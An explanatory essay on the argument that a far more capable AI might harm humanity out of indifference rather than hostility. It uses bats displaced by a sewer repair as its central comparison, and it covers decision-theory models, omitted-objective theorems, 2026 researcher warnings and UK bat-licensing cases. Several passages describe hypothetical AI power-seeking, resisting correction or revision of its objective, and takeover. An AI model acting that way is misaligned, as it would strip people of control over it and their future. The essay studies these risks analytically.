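# Why a hypercapable AI might treat humanity as expendable: the comparison with bats and sewer repairs

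## The argument and the comparison with bats

An artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could do them great harm without being hostile to them, simply because their interests conflicted with its goals. This is one of the main arguments for seeing advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and its proponents often explain it by pointing to how people treat animals.

In one such comparison, a city has to repair a stretch of sewer where a colony of bats lives. Nobody on the repair crew hates bats, and some members may be fond of them. But thousands of households depend on the sewer, so the work goes ahead. As a side effect, the colony loses its roost and some of the bats may die.

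Each part of the story has a counterpart in the argument about AI:

| In the sewer | In the argument about AI |
|---|---|
| The city and its repair crew | An AI far more capable than people |
| The repair | Whatever the AI is pursuing |
| The bats | Humanity |
| The crew's tools, plans and understanding of the job | The AI's advantage in ability |
| The bats' inability to object, or to grasp what is happening | People's inability to stop the AI or win it over |

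The comparison is imperfect. People design and train AI systems and can decide against building one, whereas bats have no say in sewer repairs. People can also see the conflict coming and argue about it. Even the bats' situation is less bleak than it sounds, since many countries have laws that limit what a crew may do to them. Other differences make the human position worse. A sewer repair ends, but a goal such as producing as much of something as possible can never be finished. People also have no other planet to move to, while bats that lose a sewer may find another roost.

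### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People build a hypercapable AI.
2. The AI pursues goals of its own.
3. Those goals give human interests little or no weight.
4. The goals sometimes conflict with human interests.
5. When they conflict, the AI can prevail.

Therefore the AI overrides human interests.

A hypercapable AI is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. Many writers call this superintelligence, though their definitions differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Menezes (2016) quotes in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, uses a stricter definition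 in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). It requires an AI to substantially surpass people in every capacity, including economic and military ones. Because this definition includes military superiority, the fifth premise almost follows from it, but the first premise becomes harder to satisfy.

The claim that someone will build such a system is a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the estimated date has quickly moved earlier since then. A system that merely matched people would not yet fit the sewer comparison, which requires a wide gap in capability between AI and humans. Bensinger and colleagues argue that this gap would open quickly, because computers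 have seldom stayed at the human level for long after reaching it. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the strongest.

In the second premise, a goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense. Rendall and colleagues argue that training can produce complex strategic behaviour whether or not a system is conscious, and they call it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls holding a similar view in January 2025, when he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now places his earlier objections among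 those that occur to people first and already have well-known rejoinders.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers or users intended. A misaligned system can still be harmless if pursuing its goals happens not to affect people, so the argument also needs the third premise, which concerns how much people's losses count to the AI. The weight an agent gives to someone's interests is how much of its own goal it would give up to spare them a given loss. A crew that would wait a week for the bats to leave, but not a year, gives the bats' interests some weight. An indifferent crew gives them zero weight and would not wait even an hour. Malice is different from indifference because a malicious crew would count harm to the bats as a gain.

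Interests are expendable to an agent if it will sacrifice them whenever its own goal gains enough by it. The bats are therefore expendable even to the patient crew once the delay grows long enough, so a little kindness in an AI would not by itself ensure that human interests aren't expendable to it. A side constraint is a rule that forbids an act however much the agent's goal would gain from it. If a crew is under a side constraint against killing bats, it has to find another way to repair the sewer or leave it broken. The cost of sparing is what an agent gives up by choosing a plan that leaves another being unharmed. For the crew, that might be a season's delay or a longer stretch of new pipe.

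One common reply to the third premise is that a very capable AI would be too intelligent to pursue a crude goal with so little care for people. The orthogonality thesis, which is meant to answer this reply, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom named the thesis in a 2012 paper. His best-known example is an AI dedicated to making paperclips. As Menezes retells it, the AI could work out how to turn the whole solar system into paperclips, and its goal would give it no reason to stop short of that.

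The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open which goals real systems will have. To address that question, the argument turns to how developers train them. Rendall and colleagues describe the difficulty with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for desired behaviour. Many different goals could produce the behaviour that developers reward, and the difference may show only once the system is at work outside its training environment. The problem would remain even if the AI understood people better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an AI may know perfectly well what people wanted, correctly predict their disapproval, and still pursue the objective it has. This requires no "ill will", only a powerful search for whatever serves the objective. Similarly, a sewer crew can know all about bats and still go ahead with its repairs.

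The fourth premise rests largely on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that proves theorems both do better with more energy and more computers, and neither can achieve much if it is switched off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, described an early form of the idea in 2008. If it holds, an AI could come into conflict with people even if its goal has nothing to do with them, because people use the same land and energy and control the off switch. It is less clear how frequent or severe such conflicts would be. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, still call it uncertain whether such an AI's goals would conflict with human ones in this way.

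On the fifth premise, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable agent with the wrong objectives, unlike an ordinary faulty machine, would work to gain and keep power against the people trying to correct it. If such agents were capable enough, or numerous enough, people could permanently lose control of their future. Carlsmith allows for many systems as well as one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case for extinction risk (or "x-risk") in numbered steps in order to criticise it, also includes the possibility that a set of ill-motivated systems could take control together. The "AI" in the premises can therefore stand for a population of machines, just as the "crew" stands for a city with its engineers and budget.

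The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, so doubts about each premise combine to make it less likely. Someone who gives each premise 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends with about 33 per cent for the conclusion. At 63 per cent each, the result is about 10 per cent. Even if a premise is false, AI could do grave damage in other ways. For example, Rendall and colleagues mention that states competing for influence could build AI that faithfully serves their own ends and cause a catastrophe with it.

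The conclusion is also weaker than headlines about the argument suggest. An AI that overrode human interests might take farmland, ignore a vote or kill everyone, and the five premises do not determine which. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, complains that much of the discussion goes from "vastly more intelligent than us" to extermination as though every step between were self-evident. He points out that a superintelligence could also negotiate, deter, make itself indispensable or go elsewhere in a solar system full of matter and energy. To get from the conclusion to extinction, one has to add that the conflict involves something people cannot live without, and that every way of sparing them would require the AI to give up more than it is willing to.

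The comparison with bats illustrates the third and fourth of these premises, since the crew gives the colony little weight and the conflict arises from a project that has nothing to do with bats. It assumes the other premises by starting with a crew that has a job to do and can clearly beat a colony of bats. Even for the third premise, the story only shows a crew giving bats little weight, and it offers no reason to expect a machine to treat people the same way. The comparison is useful for answering one doubt, whether anything would destroy people without hating them, because an everyday case of harm without hatred is enough to answer it. It is not evidence of how likely an AI is to destroy people.

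### Atoms, ants, sparrows and gorillas

The bat story belongs to a family of comparisons, and its relatives direct attention to different premises.

An early and much-repeated version of the argument doesn't involve animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. The bats are only an obstacle, so the crew can coax the colony out of the pipe without losing anything it wanted. Yudkowsky treats people as raw material, and moving them aside doesn't help if the AI has a use for the matter they are made of. His version therefore describes a harsher conflict and needs a stronger fourth premise, that the AI would use human bodies as material even when the rest of the planet is also available.

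The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants in an online question-and-answer session in 2015. In the passage, which Rendall and colleagues quote, someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project need not be an ant-hater, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The example goes further than showing harm without malice, because the harm comes from a respectable person building something useful that many readers would approve of.

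*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) has an example closer still to the sewer, an anthill in the path of a new motorway, under the heading that the risks of AI "arise from indifference, not malevolence". It also claims, as Hawking's version does not, that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior beings may be. The bat comparison does not need this claim, because what happens to the colony depends on what the crew cares about, and a cleverer crew might care more or find a way to do the job with the bats in place. Bats also make a sharper example than ants. They are mammals, and many people readily credit them with feelings, so it is harder to explain the crew's conduct by a belief that the animals feel nothing.

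The same paper warns against anthropomorphic bias, the habit of expecting human traits to appear in a machine on their own. The warning applies to all these comparisons, since each uses human conduct to predict what an AI would do. But it is a weaker objection to predicting indifference than to predicting hatred or ambition. An AI would be indifferent to people if nothing in its training made it care about them, whereas hatred would need a cause.

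Bostrom's sparrows come from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A flock decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant, and Bostrom remarks that it is "not known" how the story ends. His subject is the decision to bring the owl into the nest before anyone has learned to tame one. The sparrows, like the people building AI, make that decision themselves, whereas the bats have no part in what happens to them, so in this respect the sparrows are more like humanity. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict, or indifference, none of which is a catastrophe. Indifference here means that two parties leave each other alone, which they can do while their interests don't conflict. The reply also assumes that both sides have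 power. Bats in a sewer have none, so much of the disagreement is about whether people facing a hypercapable AI would be more like a second powerful agent or more like the bats.

Gorillas illustrate the fifth premise. In the same book, Bostrom observed that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are far stronger than people but still lost control of their future. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, makes the general point that humans dominate species that are physically stronger but cognitively weaker. The worry is that people would become the cognitively weaker species. Rendall and colleagues add that people who speculate on whether such an AI could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like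 gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

*Precedents for the unprecedented* also discusses the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers seized land and devastated Aboriginal communities while treating their values and institutions as negligible. Aboriginal people could speak, reason and protest, but this gained them little consideration from settlers who wanted their land. A stronger party can therefore disregard people who are able to object, even though the inability to object seems important in the sewer case. The colonial case is a poor guide to what a machine would want, however, because the settlers had the same basic needs as the people they displaced and wanted the same land to meet them.

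### The debate of autumn 2026

The argument came back into the news in September 2026, when a researcher resigned. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake. He described colleagues who see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

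Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (giving AI systems the goals that people intend) at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc quotes him as writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considers the current risks low. The 10 per cent figure is one informed person's judgement, with no published calculation behind it. It is also a stronger claim than the five premises, because it concerns extinction by a fairly near date.

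Coxon then told CBS News (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* or other science fiction films. The comparison is awkward for this argument because the machines in that film make war on humanity as an enemy, and the stories about bats and ants are largely meant to replace that picture.

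Sceptics answered quickly. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the AI incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that the alarm had returned just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He also treats risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value exposed to it and V how vulnerable that value is. The exposure is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, but the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall finds too imprecise to reason with. This is a fair criticism of much of the September coverage. Using numbered premises to specify what the hazard would have to be like is one way to address it.

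Mathematicians joined in as well. Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that summer, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and in early September announced a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its advisory panel because, he said, he did not know how worried he should be. In a post of 16 October, he showed why small probabilities matter so much in this debate. He calculated that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure depends on the assumption that their work would make that much difference.

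By then the comparison with animals had spread well beyond people who work on AI. Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, blames billionaires for the real danger, but thinks it wise to assume that a superintelligence would have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published on 1 October by the animal-rights group Rise for Animals, suggests that AI is already learning from how humans treat other species. Gowers wrote that the nicer people are to animals, the easier it is to hope that a superhuman AI might be nice to people, though he added that this hope is "not necessarily" realistic.

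## How a small interest is outweighed by a large project

The argument treats an AI, like the city with the broken sewer, as an agent that compares the plans open to it and picks the one with the highest value of

G + w × H

G is how much a plan advances the agent's own goal, H is how well the others fare under that plan, and w is the weight the agent gives them. Economists have modelled sympathy in much the same way since the nineteenth century, by adding a fraction of one person's welfare to what another tries to maximise.

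Suppose the agent has only two plans, one that harms the others and one that spares them. If the harmful plan makes more progress on the goal, the difference in G is the cost of sparing. The agent overrides the others when

gain in G > w × loss in H

The fourth premise, that the AI's goals sometimes conflict with human interests, means the left side is sometimes above zero. The third premise concerns the size of w.

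### The sewer in figures

The following figures are invented. Waiting until the 60 bats have left adds £15,000 to the cost of the repair, and going ahead at once kills all of them. If the city values a bat at £100, the loss of the colony counts for £6,000, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the work goes ahead. If the city values a bat at £500, the loss counts for £30,000 and the crew waits. The break-even value is £15,000 divided by 60, or £250 a bat.

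Somebody who sees the crew go ahead can infer only that the city values each bat at less than £250. A city that cares nothing for bats would do the same as one that values them at £249 each. The comparison with bats is therefore limited, because a single case of people overriding animals' interests doesn't show whether they were indifferent or just faced a high cost.

The break-even value of a bat depends on the cost of waiting and the number of bats, not on the total value of the sewer. If waiting costs £15,000, the break-even value is £250 whether the sewer serves ten houses or ten thousand. Large projects tend to outweigh small interests because delaying or rerouting them usually costs more. If waiting always adds 1 per cent to the budget, it adds £15,000 to a £1.5 million repair but £1.5 million to a £150 million one, and the break-even value rises to £25,000 a bat. More bats lower the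 break-even value, so with 6,000 in the original sewer, a value of £2.50 each would be enough to make the crew wait.

The rule is a simplification. It uses a single constant weight, whereas a city might care more about the last colony of a rare species than about one colony among hundreds. It also assumes that the agent always picks the plan with the highest score. The philosopher Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that modelling AI systems as maximisers of this kind is controversial. But an agent's choices can roughly fit the rule even if it doesn't calculate anything. Most repair crews would accept a day's delay to protect a bat colony but not a ten-year delay, though few have ever calculated how much a bat matters.

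### Four attitudes to the bats

The crew could take any of four attitudes, and the table shows what each implies with the same invented figures.

| Attitude | Value of a bat to the crew | What the crew would pay to spare all 60 | Are the bats expendable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | £0 | Nothing | Yes, for any gain at all |
| Small positive weight | £100 | Up to £6,000 | Yes, once sparing them costs more than £6,000 |
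| Negative weight | −£100 | Nothing, and it would pay up to £6,000 to be rid of them | Yes, even at some cost to the repair |
| Side constraint against killing bats | No price | Whatever it takes, or it leaves the sewer broken | No |

When waiting costs £15,000, only the crew under the side constraint waits. The other three go ahead, and only a different price would show how their attitudes differ. If an engineer found a way to work around the roost for an extra £3,000, the crew that values a bat at £100 would accept, because the colony is worth £6,000 to it. The indifferent crew would refuse even if the extra cost were £1, and the crew with a negative weight would refuse even if the method were free.

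A negative weight can come from malice, but a threat can produce the same behaviour in an agent without malice. Suppose the crew believes that the bats carry a disease that will put its workers in hospital, so removing them would speed up the repair. This crew still gives the bats zero weight, and the benefit of removing them belongs in G. As long as the threat lasts, it will spend resources to remove them, just as a malicious crew would. People could pose a similar threat to an AI, because they may be able to switch it off or build a rival to it. An indifferent AI could therefore act against people as an enemy would, though unlike a malicious one it would have no reason to continue once they stopped being a threat.

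An agent that gives the bats a small positive weight will spare them only when it would gain little by killing them. Whether it could ever gain enough to kill them depends on its goal as well as the weight. If a working sewer is worth £2 million to the city and the city wants nothing else, no plan can gain more than £2 million by killing the bats, so valuing each bat at more than about £33,333 protects the colony in every case. If the goal has no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, some gain would be large enough to outweigh the bats however high their weight.

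A side constraint removes the comparison, but it protects the bats only from the act it forbids. A crew that may not kill bats might still seal the entrance while the colony is out feeding, leaving the animals to find another roost in the cold. Almost any digging also has some small chance of killing a bat, so a constraint against taking any risk would stop the work. A workable constraint has to set a level of risk that the crew may accept, and within that level the bats are again exposed to whatever the crew finds convenient.

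### Greater capability pulls both ways

Under the decision rule, greater capability has two opposite effects on the danger an agent poses to those it cares little about.

More capable agents take on larger projects. A city with better tunnelling machines might rebuild its whole sewer network instead of patching a single stretch. The larger project runs into more roosts and costs more to stop. If waiting for a colony of 60 now costs £200,000, the break-even value rises to about £3,333 a bat, and even the city that values a bat at £500 goes ahead.

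Capable agents also have more options. The same city might spend an extra £2,000 on a machine that relines a pipe from the inside without disturbing the roost. The break-even value then falls to about £33 a bat, so the city that values a bat at £100 spares the colony.

Both effects follow from how much progress the agent loses by sparing others, which is the difference between the most it could make with any plan and the most it could make with a plan that spares them. New abilities can raise both amounts. The difference grows if they mainly improve the harmful plans and shrinks if they mainly improve the harmless ones. The definition of a hypercapable AI doesn't determine which will happen.

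The argument therefore works only if one of two further claims is true. The first is that the AI gives people some positive weight, but the growth of its projects increases the sacrifice needed to spare people faster than its new options reduce it, until the sacrifice is more than the AI would accept. The second is that the AI gives people no weight at all. Easier ways to spare people would then help very little, because an indifferent agent won't make even a trivial sacrifice for them. It also has no reason to look for a harmless plan, since looking takes time that it could spend on its goal. People would survive only if the plan that best served the AI's goal happened to spare them, as when the cheapest route for a new pipe happens to miss the roost.

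Whether a hypercapable AI would spare humanity thus depends heavily on whether it cares about people slightly or not at all, and on how much it would have to give up to spare them. Estimates of how much it would have to give up vary widely.

### Objectives that leave something out

An AI might give people a weight of exactly zero because its objective has no term for them. Nobody has to choose that weight, so it may be less unlikely than it looks.

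*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, a contractor paid only for how fast a sewer reopens will make as much noise at night as speed requires and take as little care over the brickwork as the deadline demands. The contractor has nothing against sleep or good brickwork, but neither affects the pay.

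Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem. In their model, people give a robot an objective that covers only part of what they value. The model makes these assumptions:

- People value a number of attributes of the world, L in all, and more of any attribute is better for them if the rest stay the same.
- All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so having more of any one of them uses some of it up.
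- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
- The robot keeps improving the world by this objective, with no limit on how far it goes.

The conclusion is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some omitted attribute, such as the number of bats, is still above its floor. If the robot lowers that attribute a little, its score doesn't change, because the objective doesn't include bats, but some of the shared budget becomes free. The robot can then raise its score by spending the freed budget on an attribute that the objective does include, so the state it had settled on was not final after all. It can repeat this step until the omitted attribute reaches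 its floor. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes this as the AI extracting any resources that were going to the omitted attribute and applying them elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. If the objective counts these two equally and no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' own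 calculation, the designers' total rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair they tried as the objective also eventually led to a loss.

### Which assumption fails most easily

Reducing an attribute to its minimum isn't always a disaster. Neth gives an example in which people value one feature twice as much as another, and a unit of either uses the same amount of the budget. An AI that pursues only the more valuable feature then does exactly what people would want, even though it reduces the other to its minimum. To show that the outcome is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a second theorem with a further condition, which they call compactness. Loosely, it means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level of value. Under this condition, leaving out an attribute can do arbitrarily large damage,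 provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

Another of Neth's examples shows how much depends on the floor, the lowest value a feature can take. People value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so the total value is x + y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each. In the second case, people are better off with the AI, even though it is indifferent to beauty.

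If beauty could fall as far as −10 in the same example, the AI would lower it to −10. Happiness would rise from 4.25 to about 4.32, and the total would fall to about −5.7. The AI would give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 of a unit of happiness because it would accept any loss in something with zero weight for any gain in something it values.

Of all the assumptions, compactness fails most easily. As Neth shows, it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and many reasonable ways of measuring value have such a limit. But people can still lose out when compactness fails. If we compress the values in the happiness example into a range between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank, compactness fails, but the AI still drives beauty to zero and people are still worse off.

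Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition replaces compactness, pursuing the incomplete objective to the end leaves people worse off than they are now. If the omitted feature is human survival, most people would readily accept the condition, since few think that any amount of something else would make up for everyone's death.

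The shared budget is the more important assumption for the argument about AI. A peer reviewer complained in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". These include the assumption that every attribute uses up some of the budget. If an omitted attribute uses nothing that the AI could use elsewhere, lowering it frees nothing, and the proof gives no reason for it to fall. Similarly, bats in a disused side tunnel have little to fear from a repair crew that never needs the tunnel. The fourth premise concerns whether people would be using things that a hypercapable AI wanted. The theorem assumes an answer to that question, so it cannot serve as evidence for the premise.

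The theorem also concerns only where the process ends, and Neth points out that it implies nothing about how long the damage takes. An incomplete objective may do good for years before it does harm, and people could use that time to revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep the robot beneficial, as long as it doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. They add that the robot must not hinder the revisions. A capable AI that stood to lose from a revision might hinder it, so this remedy depends on people keeping control. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, goes further and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, instead of giving them fixed objectives.

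Another remedy in the paper resembles a side constraint. If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain on its objective also benefits people. A second reviewer for NeurIPS objected that the world changes on its own. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. Likewise, a crew ordered to keep the colony at exactly 60 bats would have to remove the pups each summer. A rule against killing bats avoids this problem because it limits the crew's actions and lets the bats breed.

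### Small weights and wrong rates

The theorem covers only complete omission, but real objectives may include human interests and give them too little weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value everything people value but trade one thing against another at different rates. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, the things valued can also be the welfare of individual people, so the results also apply to whose interests count.

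Cross and colleagues study the best available compromises, the states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that for each such state, some possible agent values every attribute and yet prefers that state to all others. An agent could therefore care about everything people care about and still prefer the compromise that is worst by human values. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some ways of trading one against the other, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They stress that they have shown only that such agents are possible. How likely training is to produce one remains an open question.

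How much a small weight on others' interests protects them depends on how those interests trade off against the agent's own goal. An agent might maximise G + 0.1 × H, where G measures its own goal and H measures the interests of others, with 10 units to divide between the two. If each unit given to H is one fewer for G, the agent loses 1 and gains only 0.1 by giving a unit away, so it keeps all 10. The bats go unprotected for the same reason when they are worth £100 each and sparing them costs £250 each.

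Suppose instead that the limit is a curve, G² + H² ≤ 100. The most either side can have is still 10, but the agent gives up very little to provide the first units for the others. The same agent chooses about 9.95 for itself and 1 for the others. It gives up half a per cent of its maximum, and the others get a tenth of theirs. If the agent gave the others a weight of zero, they would get nothing on the curve either.

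## What people do when bats are in the way

A repair crew in England that found bats in a sewer and carried on working would probably be breaking the law. All bat species there are legally protected, and so are their roosts. According to *Bats*, advice for planning authorities from the government's nature agency, Natural England, it is an offence to deliberately kill, injure, capture or disturb a bat, or to destroy the place where it breeds or rests, even when the bats are away. Blocking the way into a roost is also an offence, so the crew couldn't legally seal the sewer while the colony was out feeding. *The Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017*, which contain the main offences, set a penalty of up to six months in prison, a fine, or both.

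### How a crew gets permission

The crew could still repair the sewer, because Natural England can license acts that would otherwise be crimes. Holgate (2021), in *Keir v Natural England*, a High Court judgment, set out three tests for a licence:

1. The work serves a listed purpose, such as public health, public safety or another "imperative" reason of overriding public interest, which can be social or economic.
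2. There is no satisfactory alternative.
3. The work will not be detrimental to keeping the species at a "favourable conservation status" in its natural range, which means roughly that the species can maintain its numbers and range in the long run.

Repairing a sewer that serves thousands of households should easily pass the first test. The second test requires the crew to look for a harmless plan, which an indifferent crew would have no reason to do. The third protects populations more than individual animals. The government guidance, *Protected species licences*, summarises it as a requirement that the protected species "will not be harmed", which sounds stricter than the actual test. The Wildlife Trusts (2026), a group of conservation charities, point out that the wording allows some damage to the local population in return for work that helps the species more generally.

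In terms of the decision rule, the law combines a side constraint with a limited exception. Bats of a common species are expendable if the reason is good enough and there is no other way to do the job. But no public benefit is large enough to make up for failing the third test, so for a rare species that test can work as a side constraint against harming the population. The law also sets how much risk of harm is acceptable. Holgate explains that Natural England must refuse a licence if there is reasonable scientific doubt about whether the work would harm the species' status, though it doesn't need to be absolutely certain that the work would do no harm.

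The restoration of an old masonry tunnel is a close real-life counterpart to the sewer repair. *Restoration of a heritage structure under licence*, by the project's ecological consultants, Ecology by Design, describes stonework that was failing after years of water damage. Lesser horseshoe, Natterer's and brown long-eared bats hibernated inside. Before work began, the consultants monitored the tunnel to support a licence application, and the restoration then went ahead under licence.

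People usually seem to spare the bats and still get the work done. Historic England's *Bat Surveys*, guidance from the public body that looks after historic buildings, tells owners that bats don't prevent or delay building work if the owners take them into account from the start. Finding bats halfway through causes expensive delays and may lead to prosecution. Sparing the bats then mostly means paying for a survey and a specialist, and doing the work in the right season. If a roost has to be destroyed, Natural England advises planners to insist on a replacement of the same type and to make sure the bats can carry on as before.

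### Two woods on one railway

A harder case arose at Jones Hill Wood in Buckinghamshire, on the route of HS2, a high-speed railway under construction between London and the West Midlands. The builders needed 0.7 hectares in an area of ancient woodland and had to fell 19 trees that might contain roosts. The bats at risk included the barbastelle, whose British population may be as low as 5,000. Natural England refused a licence in February 2021 because the contractors had not shown that they could pass the third test. It granted the licence on 30 March, after they provided more information.

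The licence required an ecologist to inspect the trees first and move any bats found there. Nobody could fell a tree while bats were raising young in it, or before the weather was warm enough for bats to have left hibernation. The contractors also had to put up 24 bat boxes, plant 3.2 hectares of woodland and fruit trees, and monitor the results until 2031.

Mark Keir, a campaigner against the railway, went to court, arguing that nobody could be certain these measures would make up for the loss of a barbastelle breeding roost. A judge halted the work on 16 April. HS2 Ltd, the government-owned company behind the railway, replied that if it missed the April window it would have to wait until October, at serious cost. The High Court lifted the injunction after eleven days (New Law Journal, 2021). The bats got a few weeks' delay, some boxes and a promise of new trees, but they couldn't keep the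 wood. Slater (2021), in *Bat licensing at Jones Hill Wood*, described Natural England's role as making sure that such work doesn't damage protected populations, which is a different task from saving each roost.

The same railway and law produced a far more expensive result elsewhere in the county. HS2 Ltd is covering the line beside Sheephouse Wood with about 900 metres of concrete arches and steel mesh, up to 10 metres high, so that bats can cross without being hit by trains. The structure mainly benefits Bechstein's bat, one of Britain's rarest. Murphy, Deykin and colleagues (2024), in *The Bernwood Population of Bechstein's Bats*, estimate that about 300 live in the surrounding area, or 1.4 per cent of England's total. They form at least three breeding colonies, and the nearest other known breeding population is about 50 kilometres away. According to HS2 Ltd's *Sheephouse Wood bat protection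 structure*, bat boxes and planting can be enough for more common species, but the company concluded that the law required almost complete separation from the trains for such a small, isolated population of a rare one.

HS2 Ltd puts the cost of the bat structure at £95 million in 2019 prices. Shanmugalingam and Wild (2025), the heads of the Department for Transport and HS2 Ltd, told Parliament that the £114.8 million reported in newspapers is the same estimate in 2023 prices. East West Rail, another railway project, is paying a third because the structure leaves room for its trains. Building's *Full cost of HS2 work around bat structure will be £168m* gives a higher figure for the whole section of line around the structure.

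| What the figure covers | Cost | Cost per bat, for 300 bats |
|---|---|---|
| HS2's own share of the structure, 2019 prices | £63 million | £211,000 |
| The structure, 2019 prices | £95 million | £317,000 |
| The structure, 2023 prices | £114.8 million | £383,000 |
| The whole section of line | £168 million | £560,000 |

Even the lowest of these figures is more than 800 times the £250 per bat at which the imaginary city would have waited. But they are costs per living bat. The cost per life saved is unknown, because trains wouldn't kill all 300 bats if the line were uncovered. The structure should last 120 years, so the £95 million comes to about £2,600 per bat per year, and the structure will also shelter other species.

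HS2 Ltd considered a deep tunnel, a shallower one, a different route and permanently slower trains. The deep tunnel and a complete change of route would have protected the bats, but at far greater expense. The company behaved like an agent under a side constraint and looked for the best plan the law allowed. The third test doesn't involve judging whether 300 bats are worth £95 million, so the price doesn't show that anyone values a Bechstein's bat at £317,000.

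### Defenders and critics of the structure

In November 2024 Sir Jon Thompson, then chairman of HS2 Ltd, told a rail conference that the company needed the bat barrier to appease Natural England, according to BBC News' *Bat safety barrier will cost £100m*. The Independent quotes him as saying there was "no evidence that high-speed trains interfere with bats".

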